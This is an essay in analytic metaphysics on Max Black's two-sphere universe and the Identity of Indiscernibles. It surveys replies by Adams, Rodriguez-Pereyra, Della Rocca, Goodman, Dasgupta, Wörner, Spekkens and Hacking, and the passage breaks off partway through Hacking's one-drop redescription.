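# Black's two-sphere universe, its one-sphere redescription, and goals about "this sphere"

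## Black's dialogue and what it was meant to refute

The Identity of Indiscernibles is the thesis that no two things share all their qualities and relations. If two leaves hang from a branch, one of them must have some quality, or stand in some relation, that the other does not. The Stoics held the thesis, and Thomas Aquinas held it of angels, but Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz made it a subject of its own in the decades around 1700. Among other things, he concluded from it that there are no atoms, since atoms of one kind would be exactly alike, and that space has no points or regions of its own, since these would be exactly alike too.

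Most philosophers today reject the thesis. Michael Della Rocca, quoted in Muller's *The Rise of Relationals* (2015), says their main reason is the intuitive appeal of a few imagined counterexamples. The most famous comes from Max Black's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* (1952), a dialogue between A, who finds the thesis obviously true, and B, who finds it obviously false. B asks A to imagine a universe that contains nothing except two exactly similar iron spheres. If such a universe is possible, two things could share every quality and relation and still be two. Philosophers have argued ever since about whether it is possible, and some doubt that the universe B describes has to contain two spheres.

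### Which properties count as a difference

How much the spheres can refute depends on what one lets count as a difference. Suppose everything counts, so that the thesis reads: no two things share all their properties. In symbols,

$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\big[\forall F\,(Fx \leftrightarrow Fy) \rightarrow x = y\big],$$

where $F$ ranges over every property there is. This has a very short proof, which Rodriguez-Pereyra (2006), in *How not to trivialise the Identity of Indiscernibles*, sets out in four lines. Suppose that a and b share all their properties. Everything is identical with itself, so a has the property of being identical with a. Then b must have that property too. But only a is identical with a. So b is a, and there was only ever one thing.

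On this reading the thesis is trivial. Saying that b lacks the property of being identical with a just means that b is not a, so the thesis amounts only to the claim that two things are two. In *Primitive Thisness and Primitive Identity*, Adams (1979) calls the property of being one particular thing a "thisness", his English for the medieval term "haecceity". If one of the spheres were named Castor, its thisness would be the property of being Castor, not the property of being identical with something or other, which everything has. An interesting version of the thesis has to exclude thisnesses.

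The identity of indiscernibles has to leave out more than thisnesses such as *being identical with a*, because a longer property can contain a thisness. Examples are *being identical with a and green* and *being distinct from a*, which a alone lacks. Rodriguez-Pereyra has a trickier pair, *being identical with a or green* and *being identical with a or not green*. Every green thing has the first property and everything that isn't green has the second, but anything other than a that had both would have to be green and not green at once. So only a can have both, and the trivial proof works again.

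The usual solution is to count only pure properties, which involve no particular thing. A pure property can still involve a relation to something else, as long as it isn't a relation to a particular thing. Being two miles from a tall tower is pure, but being two miles from the Eiffel Tower is impure. Adams, who calls pure properties suchnesses, counts being a homeowner as pure but owning the house at 1011 Rose Avenue in Ann Arbor as impure, even though several people might own that house one after another.

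This remedy is a bit drastic. Someone who loves Napoleon and someone who doesn't surely differ in how they are, and not merely in which person each of them is, although the property in question mentions Napoleon. So there is room for a version of the thesis that lets some impure properties in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* distinguishes three versions, each of them a claim about what must be so:

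- The weakest version: no two things share all their non-trivial properties. Impure properties count here, provided that a difference in them is a difference in how things are. Being next to the Eiffel Tower counts.
- The pure-property version: no two things share all their pure properties. Being next to a tower counts, and being next to the Eiffel Tower does not.
- The intrinsic version: no two things share all their intrinsic pure properties, roughly the ones a thing has whatever its surroundings may be. Being red counts, and being next to a tower does not.

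If two cans of Pepsi are alike down to the last atom, the intrinsic version is false, even if one can is next to a tower and the other is in a field. If each can is instead next to a tower, and the towers and everything else around the cans match exactly, the pure-property version is false too. But this case doesn't refute the weakest version, because one can is next to the Eiffel Tower and the other is next to its double, which is a non-trivial difference. The intrinsic version implies the other two, and the pure-property version implies the weakest.

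No one can be sure that any two actual cans are alike to the last atom. Leibniz made the same point about leaves and drops of water, where a close enough look may always reveal some tiny difference. Black avoids this difficulty by describing a merely possible case. Because the thesis is about what must be so, one possible counterexample is enough to refute it.

### Twenty hands and two spheres

The dialogue opens with A offering the trivial proof. B replies that to say a has the property of being identical with a is just to say that a is a, which reduces the principle to the truism that different things are different. A protests that a dull property is still a property, and B answers that anyone who wants an interesting principle to defend must take "property" more narrowly. A then asks to keep at least the relational characteristics, such as being at a distance from London, and B agrees.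 This concedes more than B seems to notice, since distance from London is an impure property. Adams complains in a footnote that Black never quite separates the pure relational properties from the impure ones, and the omission causes trouble later in the dialogue.

A's second argument is about evidence. A says we can discover that there are two things only by finding that one has a quality or a relation that the other lacks. If they are alike in all of these, no possible test could tell them apart, and a supposition that no test could confirm is meaningless. Otherwise B might have twenty hands, ten indistinguishable left ones and ten indistinguishable right ones. Every conceivable test would give the same result as if B had two, and even B could not tell the difference. Black's endnotes trace this line of thought to Bertrand Russell, who wrote in 1940 that calling two totally indistinguishable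 things "really" two seems to mean nothing.

B introduces the spheres in reply to the example of the hands. Each is made of chemically pure iron and is a mile in diameter, they have the same temperature, colour and so on, and nothing else exists. B mentions a distance only a page later, remarking that each sphere lies two miles, say, from the centre of a sphere one mile in diameter. This gives the usual picture, with two miles between the centres and a mile of empty space between the surfaces. B says that every quality and relational characteristic of one sphere also belongs to the other.

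A first repeats the charge that nobody could verify this either, so it means nothing. B answers that later, by pointing out that we can tell from the joint field of a pair of magnetic poles that there are two of them. A also tries to reason about the spheres, beginning "Consider one of the spheres, a", but B interrupts before A can finish the sentence.

### Why B will not let A name a sphere

When A asks B to consider one of the spheres, B asks which one. A replies that either will do, and that a person told to "take any book off the shelf" does not ask which. B thinks the comparison is poor, because a person can reach for a book on a shelf, but nobody can single out one of two spheres that are alone in space and perfectly symmetrical. A visitor could enter that universe, see one sphere on the left and call it "a", but the universe would then contain a visitor and would no longer be the one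 B described. Nor does it help to let "a" mean the sphere that a visitor would mark first, if one came. B compares this to talking about the first daisy on the lawn that a child would pick, if a child came along, which does not distinguish any daisy from the rest now. B adds that to name a spider in the garden, one has to catch it or describe it uniquely, and that merely thinking about spiders is not enough.

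This is partly right and partly unfair. A geometer who says "let P be a point on the circle" has not picked out a particular point either, but the proof is still valid so long as the conclusion would hold whichever point P was. A asks only for this when telling B to think of one of the spheres, no matter which. But A cannot use such reasoning to make a statement about one sphere in contrast to the other.

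A therefore tries to distinguish the spheres without naming them, on the grounds that each is at some distance from the other and at no distance from itself. B answers that both spheres have both characteristics, since each is two miles from a sphere and in the same place as itself. Later philosophers have developed A's idea much further than A does. A then argues that the spheres can be distinguished by their places, since each occupies a different one.

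B first answers that "they are in different places" just means that there is a distance between the spheres. A reasonably objects that the two statements have different meanings, because a single sphere can be in its place whether or not any other sphere exists. B partly concedes this and ends up with the better argument that, in this universe, the only reason for calling the places different is that different things occupy them. One would first have to show in some other way that the spheres were different, so their places cannot distinguish them.

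This assumes that places have no existence of their own. A could deny it and say that space is a real thing whose parts exist whether or not anything fills them. That would not help A much, because the two regions would be as alike as the spheres are. Each would contain an iron sphere and be two miles from another region containing one, so A would have added a second pair of indiscernible things.

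Next A supposes that a traveller has visited the universe and named one sphere Castor and the other Pollux. A argues that the traveller must admit that being two miles from Castor is a different property from being two miles from Pollux. B says that the two expressions would mean exactly the same. This is a mistake, and A catches it. If they meant the same, it would be a contradiction to describe something as two miles from Castor and not two miles from Pollux, but many bodies could fit that description, and Pollux already does. B then returns to the earlier complaint that A is using "Castor" and "Pollux" as though they stood for something, when they are only "a" and "b" in disguise. A makes A's best point in the dialogue by replying that the traveller's arrival can't have created any spatial properties. Perhaps nobody can name the spheres, and so nobody can name the properties, but A holds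 that the properties must be there. B finds this unintelligible, since A is insisting on something that A admits can't be said.

At this point in Black's dialogue, B offers little more than indignation. Elgin (2025), in *Haeccities and the triviality of the identity of indiscernibles*, supplies an argument. Suppose a philosopher tries to name one of two indiscernible spheres "a". If the name is ambiguous between the spheres, then "identical with a" is ambiguous too, and the trivial proof fails for the same reason that one can't infer from "bats fly" and "bats are wooden" that something wooden flies. If the name is not ambiguous, something must make it a name of this sphere and not the other. The other sphere must lack that feature, since otherwise the name would fit both, so the spheres were not indiscernible. Either way, nobody has expressed a thisness that belongs to one of two indiscernible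 things.

One could resist by saying that the name refers to one of the spheres without anything making it do so. Elgin thinks this reply has a serious drawback, since it means giving up every theory of how names get their bearers, and adds that even then one sphere would have the property of being what "a" refers to, while the other would not. This last point works better against the traveller, who is in the universe with the spheres and brings new relations into it, than against a philosopher who only talks about them from outside. The philosopher adds nothing to the spheres' universe, so any difference the talk makes is not a difference there. But the philosopher also has no way to attach the name to one sphere, as B says.

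Elgin does not take this to show that the missing properties don't exist. A proof about any x and any y might still establish the trivial version of the thesis without naming either. Elgin thinks the matter depends on whether one may generalise about properties that nobody can express, and A and B plainly disagree about this.

### Which version the spheres threaten

B did not need to forbid the names to argue against the pure-property version. The spheres are arranged so that swapping them leaves every qualitative fact unchanged. If one sphere had a pure property, the other would have it after the swap. But since the swap changes nothing qualitative, the other must have had it before as well. The spheres therefore share every pure property, including relational ones such as being two miles from an iron sphere.

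Impure properties behave differently. The swap turns "two miles from Castor" into "two miles from Pollux", and Pollux has the first property while Castor has the second. B could therefore have granted A the traveller, the names and both properties, and replied that the properties don't count because they are impure. B comes close to this when answering A's remark about distance, by speaking of the centre of *a* sphere one mile in diameter. If the two-sphere universe is possible, it refutes the pure-property version, and the intrinsic version along with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Black was aiming at the pure-property version.

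The weakest version, by contrast, may survive. Rodriguez-Pereyra counts being one metre from *a* among the properties that are impure but not trivial, and being two miles from Castor is a property of the same sort. If there is such a property, whether or not anybody can name it, the spheres differ in it and the weakest version stands. B's ban on names matters only here, and to refute this version B must also hold that where the name is impossible, the property doesn't exist. B is not very well placed to insist on this, having allowed A to use distance from London early on.

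### Two Napoleons

After the traveller, A argues that words like "distance" and "diameter" have a sense in our universe because we can measure things in it, whereas a universe of two spheres contains no ruler to give them one. A holds that an arrangement cannot be called spatial unless it includes at least three things, just as a game of chess needs at least thirty-five: thirty-two pieces, a board and two players. A does not claim that every universe must contain three things.

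B is happy to add a ruler, because the argument needs the universe to be symmetrical, not empty. B can add as many things as anyone likes while the symmetry remains, provided, as A points out and B agrees, that the number is even. B describes a plane running through all of space, with everything that happens on one side duplicated at an equal distance on the other. Such a universe can contain compasses, weighing machines, and two Battles of Waterloo, with a Napoleon surrendering in each. Whenever a man marries, his twin marries the bride's twin.

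This does settle the worry about measurement, and it shows that the example does not depend on iron spheres. Adams mentions further universes of this kind, including one that repeats itself to infinity in every direction. But the richer universe also allows A to raise new objections. A says that sensible inhabitants would never believe in the duplicates. They would take the second Napoleon for a reflection, and would say that a man who walked straight at the "mirror" had come back to his own starting point. B answers that they might say so until the twins first behaved differently. A points out that B is now changing the universe, and B has to withdraw the remark. A then asks what happens to a man's body while he is crossing the plane, and whether it would shrink to nothing and grow again. B admits not having thought of that. When A adds that one of the Napoleons would have his heart on the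 wrong side, B replaces the plane with a centre of symmetry that no material body can pass through.

The repairs look a little desperate, and A complains that B's universes are becoming as plentiful as blackberries. None of these problems affects the two-sphere universe, because the spheres have no hearts that could be on the wrong side and nothing has to cross from one half of the universe to the other.

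### Whether B assumed the conclusion

Near the end, A makes a simpler complaint. B began by describing two spheres that are alike in every quality, and concludes that two things can be alike in every quality. A says the conclusion naturally follows from the description, because the two are the same claim.

B answers that the description was never meant as a proof. The thesis is that something is impossible, and B has described a case of it. If the case is impossible after all, the description must contain a hidden contradiction, and it is up to A to find it. As a parallel, B says that someone who had to show that it is logically possible for nothing to be seen could ask A to imagine a universe in which everybody is blind.

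This is a fair point about the burden of proof, since counterexamples normally work this way, but the parallel is weaker than it looks. Both sides can describe a universe of blind people without first agreeing about whether anything in it is seen, and reaching the conclusion takes a further step, however short. The spheres involve no such step, because the word "two" is in the description from the first line, and A thinks nobody is entitled to that word once the spheres have been made alike in everything else. Hacking (1975), in *The Identity of Indiscernibles*, takes A's side on this. Hacking writes that blandly asserting that there are two objects is not enough, and that someone who wants to count two in an imagined universe has to give an argument for it.

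Hacking's immediate target was an older example. In 1781 Kant, in *The Amphiboly of Concepts of Reflection*, an appendix within the *Critique of Pure Reason*, asked readers to think of two drops of water and to disregard every internal difference between them, of quality or of quantity. They are still two, according to Kant, because they are in different places at the same time. Leibniz would have been right if we knew things through concepts alone, since two drops that fall under all the same concepts would then be one drop. But we meet drops of water in space, and one part of space lies outside another however similar the two parts may be. Muller treats Kant's drops and Black's spheres as one and the same case. (Black's own endnotes mention a different forerunner, C. D. Broad's universe of two bodiless minds exactly alike. Broad would not have accepted the spheres, because Broad thought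 that separation in space already involves a dissimilarity.)

Muller is right about the objects. But Kant counted two because there are two places, and B explicitly rejects that reason, since in B's universe there are two places only because there are two spheres. The remaining reason for counting two is the two miles between the spheres. Whether that distance is enough to make them two depends on whether a thing can be at a distance from itself. Only A takes up that question in the dialogue, in a passing remark about the man who walks towards the mirror and comes back to where he began.

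## Two spheres that differ in nothing but being two

Adams assumes that nothing can be at a distance from itself, though he admits in a footnote that William of Ockham denied this. If he is right, the two miles between Castor and Pollux show that there are two spheres, but the distance need not be what makes them two. On Adams's view, the distance is only our evidence that Castor is one thing and Pollux another. Their being distinct is a basic fact that no quality, relation or place explains.

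Adams thinks we can't establish this view just by noting that we can name a person without knowing any description that fits that person alone. Leibniz could agree that we name Alexander the Great without grasping his full qualitative concept, which Leibniz took to be infinitely long and surveyable only by God. And if the Identity of Indiscernibles held both for things and for whole possible universes, every thing would have a pure property that belonged to it alone, namely being one way in one kind of universe, or another way in another kind, and so on through every universe the thing could have inhabited. Its thisness would be equivalent to that property, and it would be hard to show that we needed the thisness as something extra. So anyone who takes distinctness as basic has to find a counterexample to the Identity of Indiscernibles. Black offered one, but gave no reason to think it possible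 beyond its seeming so.

### The impure globe and the two dreamers

Adams tries to supply a reason. No one doubts that there could be two iron globes, one of which contains a small chemical impurity that the other lacks. Leibniz would count two, because the globes differ in a pure property. Adams argues that whether two objects can stand a given distance apart does not depend on small differences in colour or chemistry, so the same pair is also possible without the impurity.

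The second example is about minds. Adams doubts that physical objects are basic features of reality, but is more confident about sentient beings. Adams imagines having a twin who lives almost exactly the same life in a matching part of the universe. One night, when both are 27, each has a nightmare about being chased by a fire-breathing dragon. The only initial difference is that Adams's dragon has ten horns and the twin's has seven. Neither pays much attention to the horns, so any further differences stay small and local. But surely Adams's dragon could also have had seven horns, and then there would have been two people who shared every pure property.

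Adams is careful to say what this takes:

1. The dreamers are two people in the original universe. The horns prove it, so even a follower of Leibniz has to agree.
2. In the universe where both dragons have seven horns, there could be someone who is Adams and someone who is the twin. This is an assumption about transworld identity, meaning the identity of a person in one possible universe with a person in another.
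3. Identity is transitive. If Adams and the twin were one person in the second universe, they would have to be one person in the first as well, and they are not.
4. What someone could have dreamed can be a pure property. Adams could have dreamed of ten horns, so the twin must be someone who could have done so too, or they would still differ. There must therefore be a third possible universe, in which the twin's dragon has ten horns and Adams's has seven.

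A believer in the Identity of Indiscernibles will reject the second assumption, and say that without the difference in horns there would be only one dreamer, or no such universe at all. Adams defends the second and fourth assumptions by considering the twins at 22. Nothing has happened yet to distinguish them, but they are already two people, and whether they are two can't depend on a dream that is still five years away. So they would have been two even if the dreams had matched. Nor is it fixed at 22 which of them will meet which dragon. (This means that the universe of the dreamers is not fully deterministic, since people with matching pasts go on to have different dreams. Adams thinks it possible all the same.)

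I think this is the best part of the argument. An opponent can reply that the twins do differ at 22, because one of them is five years away from dreaming of ten horns. But if no two people can be alike for their whole lives, then two people who have been alike so far must differ later. They couldn't both die tonight in the same way, and it's hard to see what could prevent that.

### Do the twins have to be so alike?

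In *The argument from almost indiscernibles*, Rodriguez-Pereyra (2016) reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that there could be things that share almost all their pure properties. The second is that if there could be such things, there could also be things that share all of them. Rodriguez-Pereyra grants the first premise but finds the second far from obvious, since many claims of the same form are false. Two brothers with no families of their own can share almost all their family relations, but they can't share all of them, because each is the other's brother but not his own. Two sets can share almost all their members, but not all, because sets with the same members are the same set.

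Adams seems to rely on the idea that a thing could have been slightly different while everything else stayed as it was. This is plausible, but it isn't enough to show that two slightly different spheres could have been exactly alike. Suppose that one sphere is at 20 degrees and the other at 20.1. The idea implies that the first sphere could have been slightly warmer, but 20.05 degrees is slightly warmer and still leaves a gap. However small the gap is, some slight change will fail to close it, and the idea implies only that *some* slight change is possible.

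One could perhaps add the stronger principle that if two things could each have exactly the same intrinsic properties, both could have them together. This gives us a pair of matching spheres, but we could have started with spheres as different as we liked. The initial similarity is also unnecessary if the impurity is a removable speck of iron on the surface of one sphere. Rodriguez-Pereyra agrees that the sphere could have existed without the speck, but the same reasoning would work for a mountain, since a removable part need not be small (the United States could exist without Alaska). Nor is similarity needed if we imagine that the dreamers' universe ended just before the night of the dreams, because they could then have been about to lead very different lives. So the argument either lacks support or doesn't need twins that are almost alike.

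This counts against Adams's twins argument, but not against the view that distinctness is basic, since anyone who accepts the added principles can derive two indiscernible spheres directly from them. But Leibniz would not accept the starting points. For instance, the sphere with the speck is already exactly like the other sphere apart from the speck, so there are two things that match in every intrinsic respect, which Leibniz denied was possible.

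### Taking everything else away

Rodriguez-Pereyra's book *Two Arguments for the Identity of Indiscernibles* (2022) gives an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry outlines. It starts with two objects that share all their intrinsic pure properties and stand in symmetrical and independent relations to each other in space, time and causation. If nothing else had existed, the two objects would share their relational pure properties as well. The symmetry matters because, if one object had produced the other, they would still differ even if nothing else had existed.

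For example, suppose there are two matching spheres and a red planet that is nearer to one of them. Only one sphere has the relational pure property of being nearer to a red planet, so the two are not a counterexample to the pure-property version of the thesis. Removing the planet removes this difference without touching either sphere. Anyone who denies that both spheres could remain has to explain how the absence of a distant planet could rule one of them out. This seems to me more persuasive than removing an impurity, because we never have to imagine a sphere's own qualities changing.

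But the argument assumes that two things can match in every intrinsic respect. In 2016 Rodriguez-Pereyra had criticised a similar subtraction argument for this, saying it could not persuade anyone with serious doubts about such things. In the book he therefore argues separately that intrinsic pure properties can be shared all together as well as one at a time, so two objects could have any set of them that one object could have. He does not rely on the more familiar idea that a new possible universe can be made by combining duplicates of things from other universes. If the two originals are duplicates of each other, a single object would be a duplicate of both, and the new universe might contain just one object at a distance from itself. Hacking would say something similar about the spheres left after the subtraction. Adams replies that being two rather than one can be a real difference without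 any further difference underlying it.

The two arguments in the title of Rodriguez-Pereyra's book defend the weakest version of the Identity of Indiscernibles, which allows impure properties to count. One of them starts from the premise that Castor exists in time because Castor exists at some particular moment, and not because Pollux does. *Existing in time because Castor exists at that moment* is then a property that only Castor has, and Rodriguez-Pereyra regards it as a difference in how the spheres are. It looks to me a lot like a difference in which sphere each of them is. A defender of basic distinctness could probably concede it without losing anything.

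### If one sphere outlasts the other

One can hold that there are two indiscernible spheres without holding that it makes any difference which is which. Murphy (2025), in *Haecceitism and Symmetry-Breaking*, distinguishes these claims. A single possible universe with two indiscernible spheres is enough to refute the Identity of Indiscernibles. To show that facts about particular things go beyond the qualitative facts, one needs two possible universes that differ despite matching in every qualitative fact.

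Murphy's two candidate universes both begin with Castor and Pollux existing for one second, exactly alike. Castor then lasts another second alone in one universe, and Pollux does in the other. A qualitative description of either would fit both, because it would mention only a sphere that outlasts another. There are good reasons to think both are possible. The two histories are the same until one sphere vanishes, so if the shared part could continue with Castor, surely it could continue with Pollux. And if each sphere has an independent, chancy power to go out of existence, then either could have gone first.

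Adams used a similar case, in which one of two otherwise everlasting spheres is destroyed. In *Qualitative Grounds*, Russell (2016) considers how Shamik Dasgupta could answer it. Dasgupta had proposed that all facts about particular things hold in virtue of qualitative facts, though Russell mentions that Dasgupta has since changed his mind. On this proposal, there is strictly only one possible universe here, a qualitative pattern in which one sphere survives another. In a looser sense there are two, because there are two ways to match the original pair with the surviving sphere and the destroyed one.

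This accounts for our feeling that either sphere could have survived, but it doesn't settle whether Castor, strictly speaking, would have been the survivor if the pattern had been realised. Nothing about the original spheres favours Castor over Pollux. Russell argues that Dasgupta's view leads naturally to the answer that this is indeterminate, and that it is then difficult to stop the indeterminacy from spreading to ordinary facts about which thing did what. Murphy considers other ways of resisting the pair of universes and finds a serious drawback in each, but leaves open whether the drawbacks are acceptable.

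### Twenty spheres in one place

If two things can be distinct without explanation, it is not clear what stops us from counting far too many things. Della Rocca's *Two Spheres, Twenty Spheres, and the Identity of Indiscernibles* (2005) presses this point. Suppose that where we would ordinarily say there is one sphere, there are twenty, all in the same place and with exactly the same parts. Hardly anyone thinks this is possible, and the natural reason is that nothing would make them twenty. But someone who takes distinctness as basic thinks that nothing has to make them twenty. If the lack of an explanation counts against the twenty spheres, it should also count against Black's two.

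Della Rocca's argument relies on the Principle of Sufficient Reason, which says that every fact has an explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, the argument needs a version strong enough to cover facts about which things are distinct, and Della Rocca acknowledges that not everyone will accept so strong a version. But the twenty spheres are also a challenge to people who reject the principle. They presumably don't believe in the twenty either, and they should be able to say why.

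One reply is that Black's spheres are two miles apart, while the twenty have no distance between them. If being apart is enough for being two, as Murphy assumes in describing Castor and Pollux, we have a reason to count two spheres in Black's case but no reason to count twenty in the other. This explains why we don't *believe* in twenty spheres, but it doesn't show that there couldn't be twenty, because things might be distinct without being apart.

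Another reply appeals to parts. A sphere is nothing over and above the iron in it, so the same iron can't make up a second sphere. This rules out the twenty spheres but allows Black's two, which have no iron in common. Della Rocca can ask why things with the same parts must be the same thing. Answering that they would otherwise be distinct for no reason would concede his point. But the defender can appeal instead to what spheres are, which doesn't require any two things to differ in quality.

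I think this works for spheres. It does not work for things without parts, such as twenty point-sized particles in one place. In that case, a defender of basic distinctness must either add a principle that rules out the arrangement or take the uncomfortable but not absurd position that it is possible but we have no reason to believe it occurs.

### Which sphere would have been the heavier?

In the undated draft *Consequences of conditional excluded middle*, Goodman accepts that there could be two duplicate iron spheres and nothing else, and says that attempts to redescribe them as one sphere are bizarre. But Goodman argues that the spheres would still differ in a pure property.

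The argument uses a principle about counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been different. Write $p > q$ for "if $p$ had been the case, $q$ would have been the case". Conditional excluded middle is the principle that, for any $p$ and $q$,

$$(p > q) \lor (p > \neg q).$$

By this principle, a coin that nobody ever flips either would have landed heads if flipped or would not have.

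Goodman's spheres orbit each other in otherwise empty space. Let $Dxy$ mean that $x$ and $y$ are two such spheres, let $Hxy$ mean that $x$ is heavier than $y$, and let $x \not\approx y$ mean that one of them is heavier than the other. Now define a property:

$$\Pi x =_{\mathrm{df}} \exists y\,\big(Dxy \wedge [\,(x \not\approx y) > Hxy\,]\big).$$

A sphere has this property if it would have been the heavier one, had the two spheres differed in weight. The steps are then as follows:

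1. By conditional excluded middle, if the spheres had differed in weight, either Castor would have been the heavier or Castor would not have been. The same goes for Pollux.
2. It can't be that each of them would have been the heavier.
3. It can't be that each of them would have failed to be the heavier.
4. There is only one such pair, so the "$y$" in the definition can only be the other sphere.
5. Therefore exactly one of the spheres has the property.

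The definition mentions no particular thing, so the property appears to be pure. With three spheres, one first picks out the sphere that would have been heaviest, then distinguishes the other two in the same way. Goodman also proves, more generally, that if two things share all their pure properties, they could not have differed in any of them. He admits that this is not quite the Identity of Indiscernibles, because some things might be necessarily alike. But it is hard to think of two physical objects that could not have differed.

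The philosopher David Lewis rejected the principle, which is a natural response, but Goodman has some good arguments for keeping it. If someone asks how the unflipped coin would have landed, we say "I don't know", which would be a strange answer if there were nothing to know. And if you were one of two duplicate people alone in space, you would find it hard to deny that if one of you had been heavier, either it would have been you or it would have been the other person.

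Another response is that "would have" is not purely qualitative, and that it favours one sphere by covertly referring to particular things. Goodman replies that Black's universe could contain spheres that do not actually exist, and our word "would" can't covertly refer to those. If Goodman is right, swapping the spheres changes at least one qualitative fact. B's remark about the daisy a child *would* pick applies here too, but Goodman thinks B was expressing disbelief rather than giving an argument.

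However, Goodman finds it natural to say that it is *indeterminate* which sphere would have been heavier. In that case the spheres may still share all the pure properties they determinately have, and Goodman allows that Black's example refutes a version of the thesis restricted to those properties. I doubt that defenders of basic distinctness need much more. They can accept that one sphere or the other has Goodman's property but deny that this is what makes them two, because nothing about either sphere settles which of them has it.

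### Rings and absolute velocity

Dasgupta's original reason for doing without basic facts about particular things came from physics. Wörner (2024) reconstructs the argument and replies to it in *Identifying Primitive Individuals*.

When we say that a car is going at 55 miles an hour, we mean relative to the road. Its absolute velocity would be its speed and direction relative to space itself. If Newton's laws of motion and gravity were the whole truth about how things move, nobody could detect, even with instruments, whether the universe was at rest or everything in it was drifting together at 1,000 miles an hour towards Alpha Centauri. Dasgupta says that physicists take this as a good reason to deny that there is any absolute velocity. Facts about which particular thing is which seem to be undetectable in the same way. If you throw a silver ring in the air, a different ring with exactly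 the same qualities would have followed the same path and had the same effect on every instrument. So, Dasgupta argues, we have a good reason to deny that there are basic facts about which ring it is.

Wörner replies that we may still know what we can't detect in this sense. Suppose you hold a ring in each hand and name them Lefty and Righty. You know that Lefty is in your left hand. If the rings had been the other way round from the start, you would have noticed no difference. But you would also have given the names the other way round, so your beliefs would still have been true, and you are never at risk of being wrong.

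Velocity is different. You could name the universe's velocity and know that it is the same today as it was yesterday, but you could not find out whether the universe is at rest, even though there is a definite fact about this that you could state. Wörner suspects that this kind of ignorance is what is wrong with absolute velocity. The case of the rings involves no such ignorance.

Dasgupta believes that you can be ignorant of something that can't be put into words. If history repeated itself exactly every three trillion years, with no first cycle and no last, it seems that you wouldn't know which cycle you were in. But nothing would distinguish one cycle from another, so you couldn't say what you didn't know. If a single electron had been slightly out of place three thousand cycles ago, you could say that you didn't know how many cycles you were from that one. Dasgupta thinks it would be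 absurd for one electron to make the difference between knowledge and ignorance, and concludes that you would be ignorant in the first case too.

Wörner answers with a dilemma. In real life we have no access to other cycles, so we can express our ignorance, for instance by saying that we don't know whether there was a first cycle and whether this is it. If we had complete access to them, we could find the odd electron and count from it, so we would not be ignorant in the case that was supposed to persuade us.

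I find this convincing about the rings, but Wörner's reply depends on someone being there to hold them. No one in Black's universe can point at a sphere. Adams avoids this problem by putting us on one of the globes and our exact doubles on the other, so that we can say that this globe is not that one. If the universe contains only the spheres, Wörner can say only that nobody is there to be ignorant of which one is Castor. That blocks the comparison with velocity, but it gives us no positive reason to believe that Castor has a thisness.

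### How far Leibniz's method reaches

Dasgupta's argument is an instance of a more general rule that Spekkens finds in Leibniz's letters to Samuel Clarke (*The ontological identity of empirical indiscernibles*, 2019). If a theory implies both that two scenarios are different in reality and that no possible observation could tell them apart, Spekkens says that we should reject the theory and find one on which they are the same scenario.

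Spekkens credits Einstein with using the rule repeatedly. In 1905 the accepted theory gave one account of a magnet moving past a wire and another of a wire moving past a magnet, but the current in the wire was the same in both cases. Einstein looked for a theory in which only the relative motion of the magnet and the wire mattered.

Spekkens allows that the two scenarios make perfect sense, but claims that the best explanation of why nobody can tell them apart is that there is only one of them. A's complaint is different: that a supposition no test could confirm is meaningless. Spekkens's rule still allows us to believe in things we can't see. Prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall may infer that the objects casting them have three-dimensional shapes, because the shapes explain the shadows. But they should not add that each object has a colour that makes no difference to its shadow.

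The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that there is no reason why humans should be able to observe everything real. Spekkens answers that the rule concerns what *any* observer in the universe could find out, not just humans, and that it makes sense even for a universe with no observers. This is a good answer to the charge of parochialism, but it doesn't show that reality can't contain a difference that no observer could find. For that we have to rely on the rule's record, which is impressive but not conclusive. For example, quantum theory has no model of the standard kind that respects a closely related principle. Spekkens takes this as a reason to look for a different kind of model, but someone else could take it as a reason to doubt the rule.

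If we accept the rule anyway, it counts against the idea that two possible universes could differ only in having Castor and Pollux swapped. It also counts against Murphy's pair, where a different sphere survives in each universe. No observation could distinguish the members of either pair, so a theory that treats them as different contains something like the colours in the cave.

It does not follow that there is only one sphere, because the rule compares whole scenarios, whereas the Identity of Indiscernibles compares things within a scenario. Someone who gives up thisnesses entirely can still say that there is a sphere and, two miles away, another exactly like it. Wörner counts the fact that someone is distinct from someone among the general facts, which name no one, and Dasgupta's argument does not challenge such facts. Murphy also thinks that someone who takes qualitative facts as basic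 can accept Black's universe.

Using Leibniz's method to argue against the second sphere would require a one-sphere scenario that no observation could distinguish from Black's. An ordinary universe with one sphere fails this test because a traveller who left the sphere in a straight line would never reach an iron sphere two miles away. The space would have to be one in which the traveller could go two miles in a straight line and arrive back at the same sphere.

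## No fact about the number: Hacking's redescription

Hacking's 1975 paper contains no curved space and never mentions Black's spheres, though philosophers usually credit it with the idea of such a space. In Forrest's older Stanford Encyclopedia entry, for example, Hacking reinterprets Black's universe as one sphere in a non-Euclidean space, where a journey from one sphere to its twin becomes a journey around space and back to the same sphere. The paper's main example is Kant's two drops of water, and the only thing in it that closes up on itself is time, in a reply to the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Adams put the sphere into curved space four years later, as something Hacking could have said.

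Hacking's own argument depends on how much we may assume about the laws of nature in a universe we have made up, not on finding a space of the right shape. This makes it more general than the usual summary suggests, and harder to assess.

### One drop where Kant counted two

Hacking presents the argument as an exchange between K, who speaks for Kant, and L, who speaks for Leibniz. K starts with two real drops on a window pane, takes away the window and everything else in the world, and says two indistinguishable drops are left, while L says there is only one. L asks K to list every truth about the imagined universe in purely general terms, leaving out only "There are two drops", which is in dispute. L claims that everything on the list will also be true of a universe with one drop.

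K replies to L that every drop is ten diameters from a drop, which seems true of two drops and false of one. Hacking agrees that this settles the matter if Newton was right and space exists independently of the things in it. But Leibniz thought that spatial relations hold between objects and depend on what objects there are. On that view, K can't infer from the distance of ten diameters that there are two drops, because K and L disagree about whether that distance has two drops at its ends or the same drop at both. K must first show in some other way that there are two drops, or that space is absolute.

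To use absolute space to get a second drop, K would have to say that a universe in which both drops move ten yards along together differs from one in which they stay still. Hacking thinks nobody should treat a "non-difference" like that as real just to make the drops two.

L leaves out "There are two drops" because it is disputed, even though it names no particular drop and so is as general as anything else on K's list. In fairness, L must also leave out "There is only one drop". "No drop is ten diameters from itself" must go too, since K accepts it and L denies it. The two lists then match, but this shows only that the remaining truths don't fix the number of drops. It could still be a further fact that there are two.

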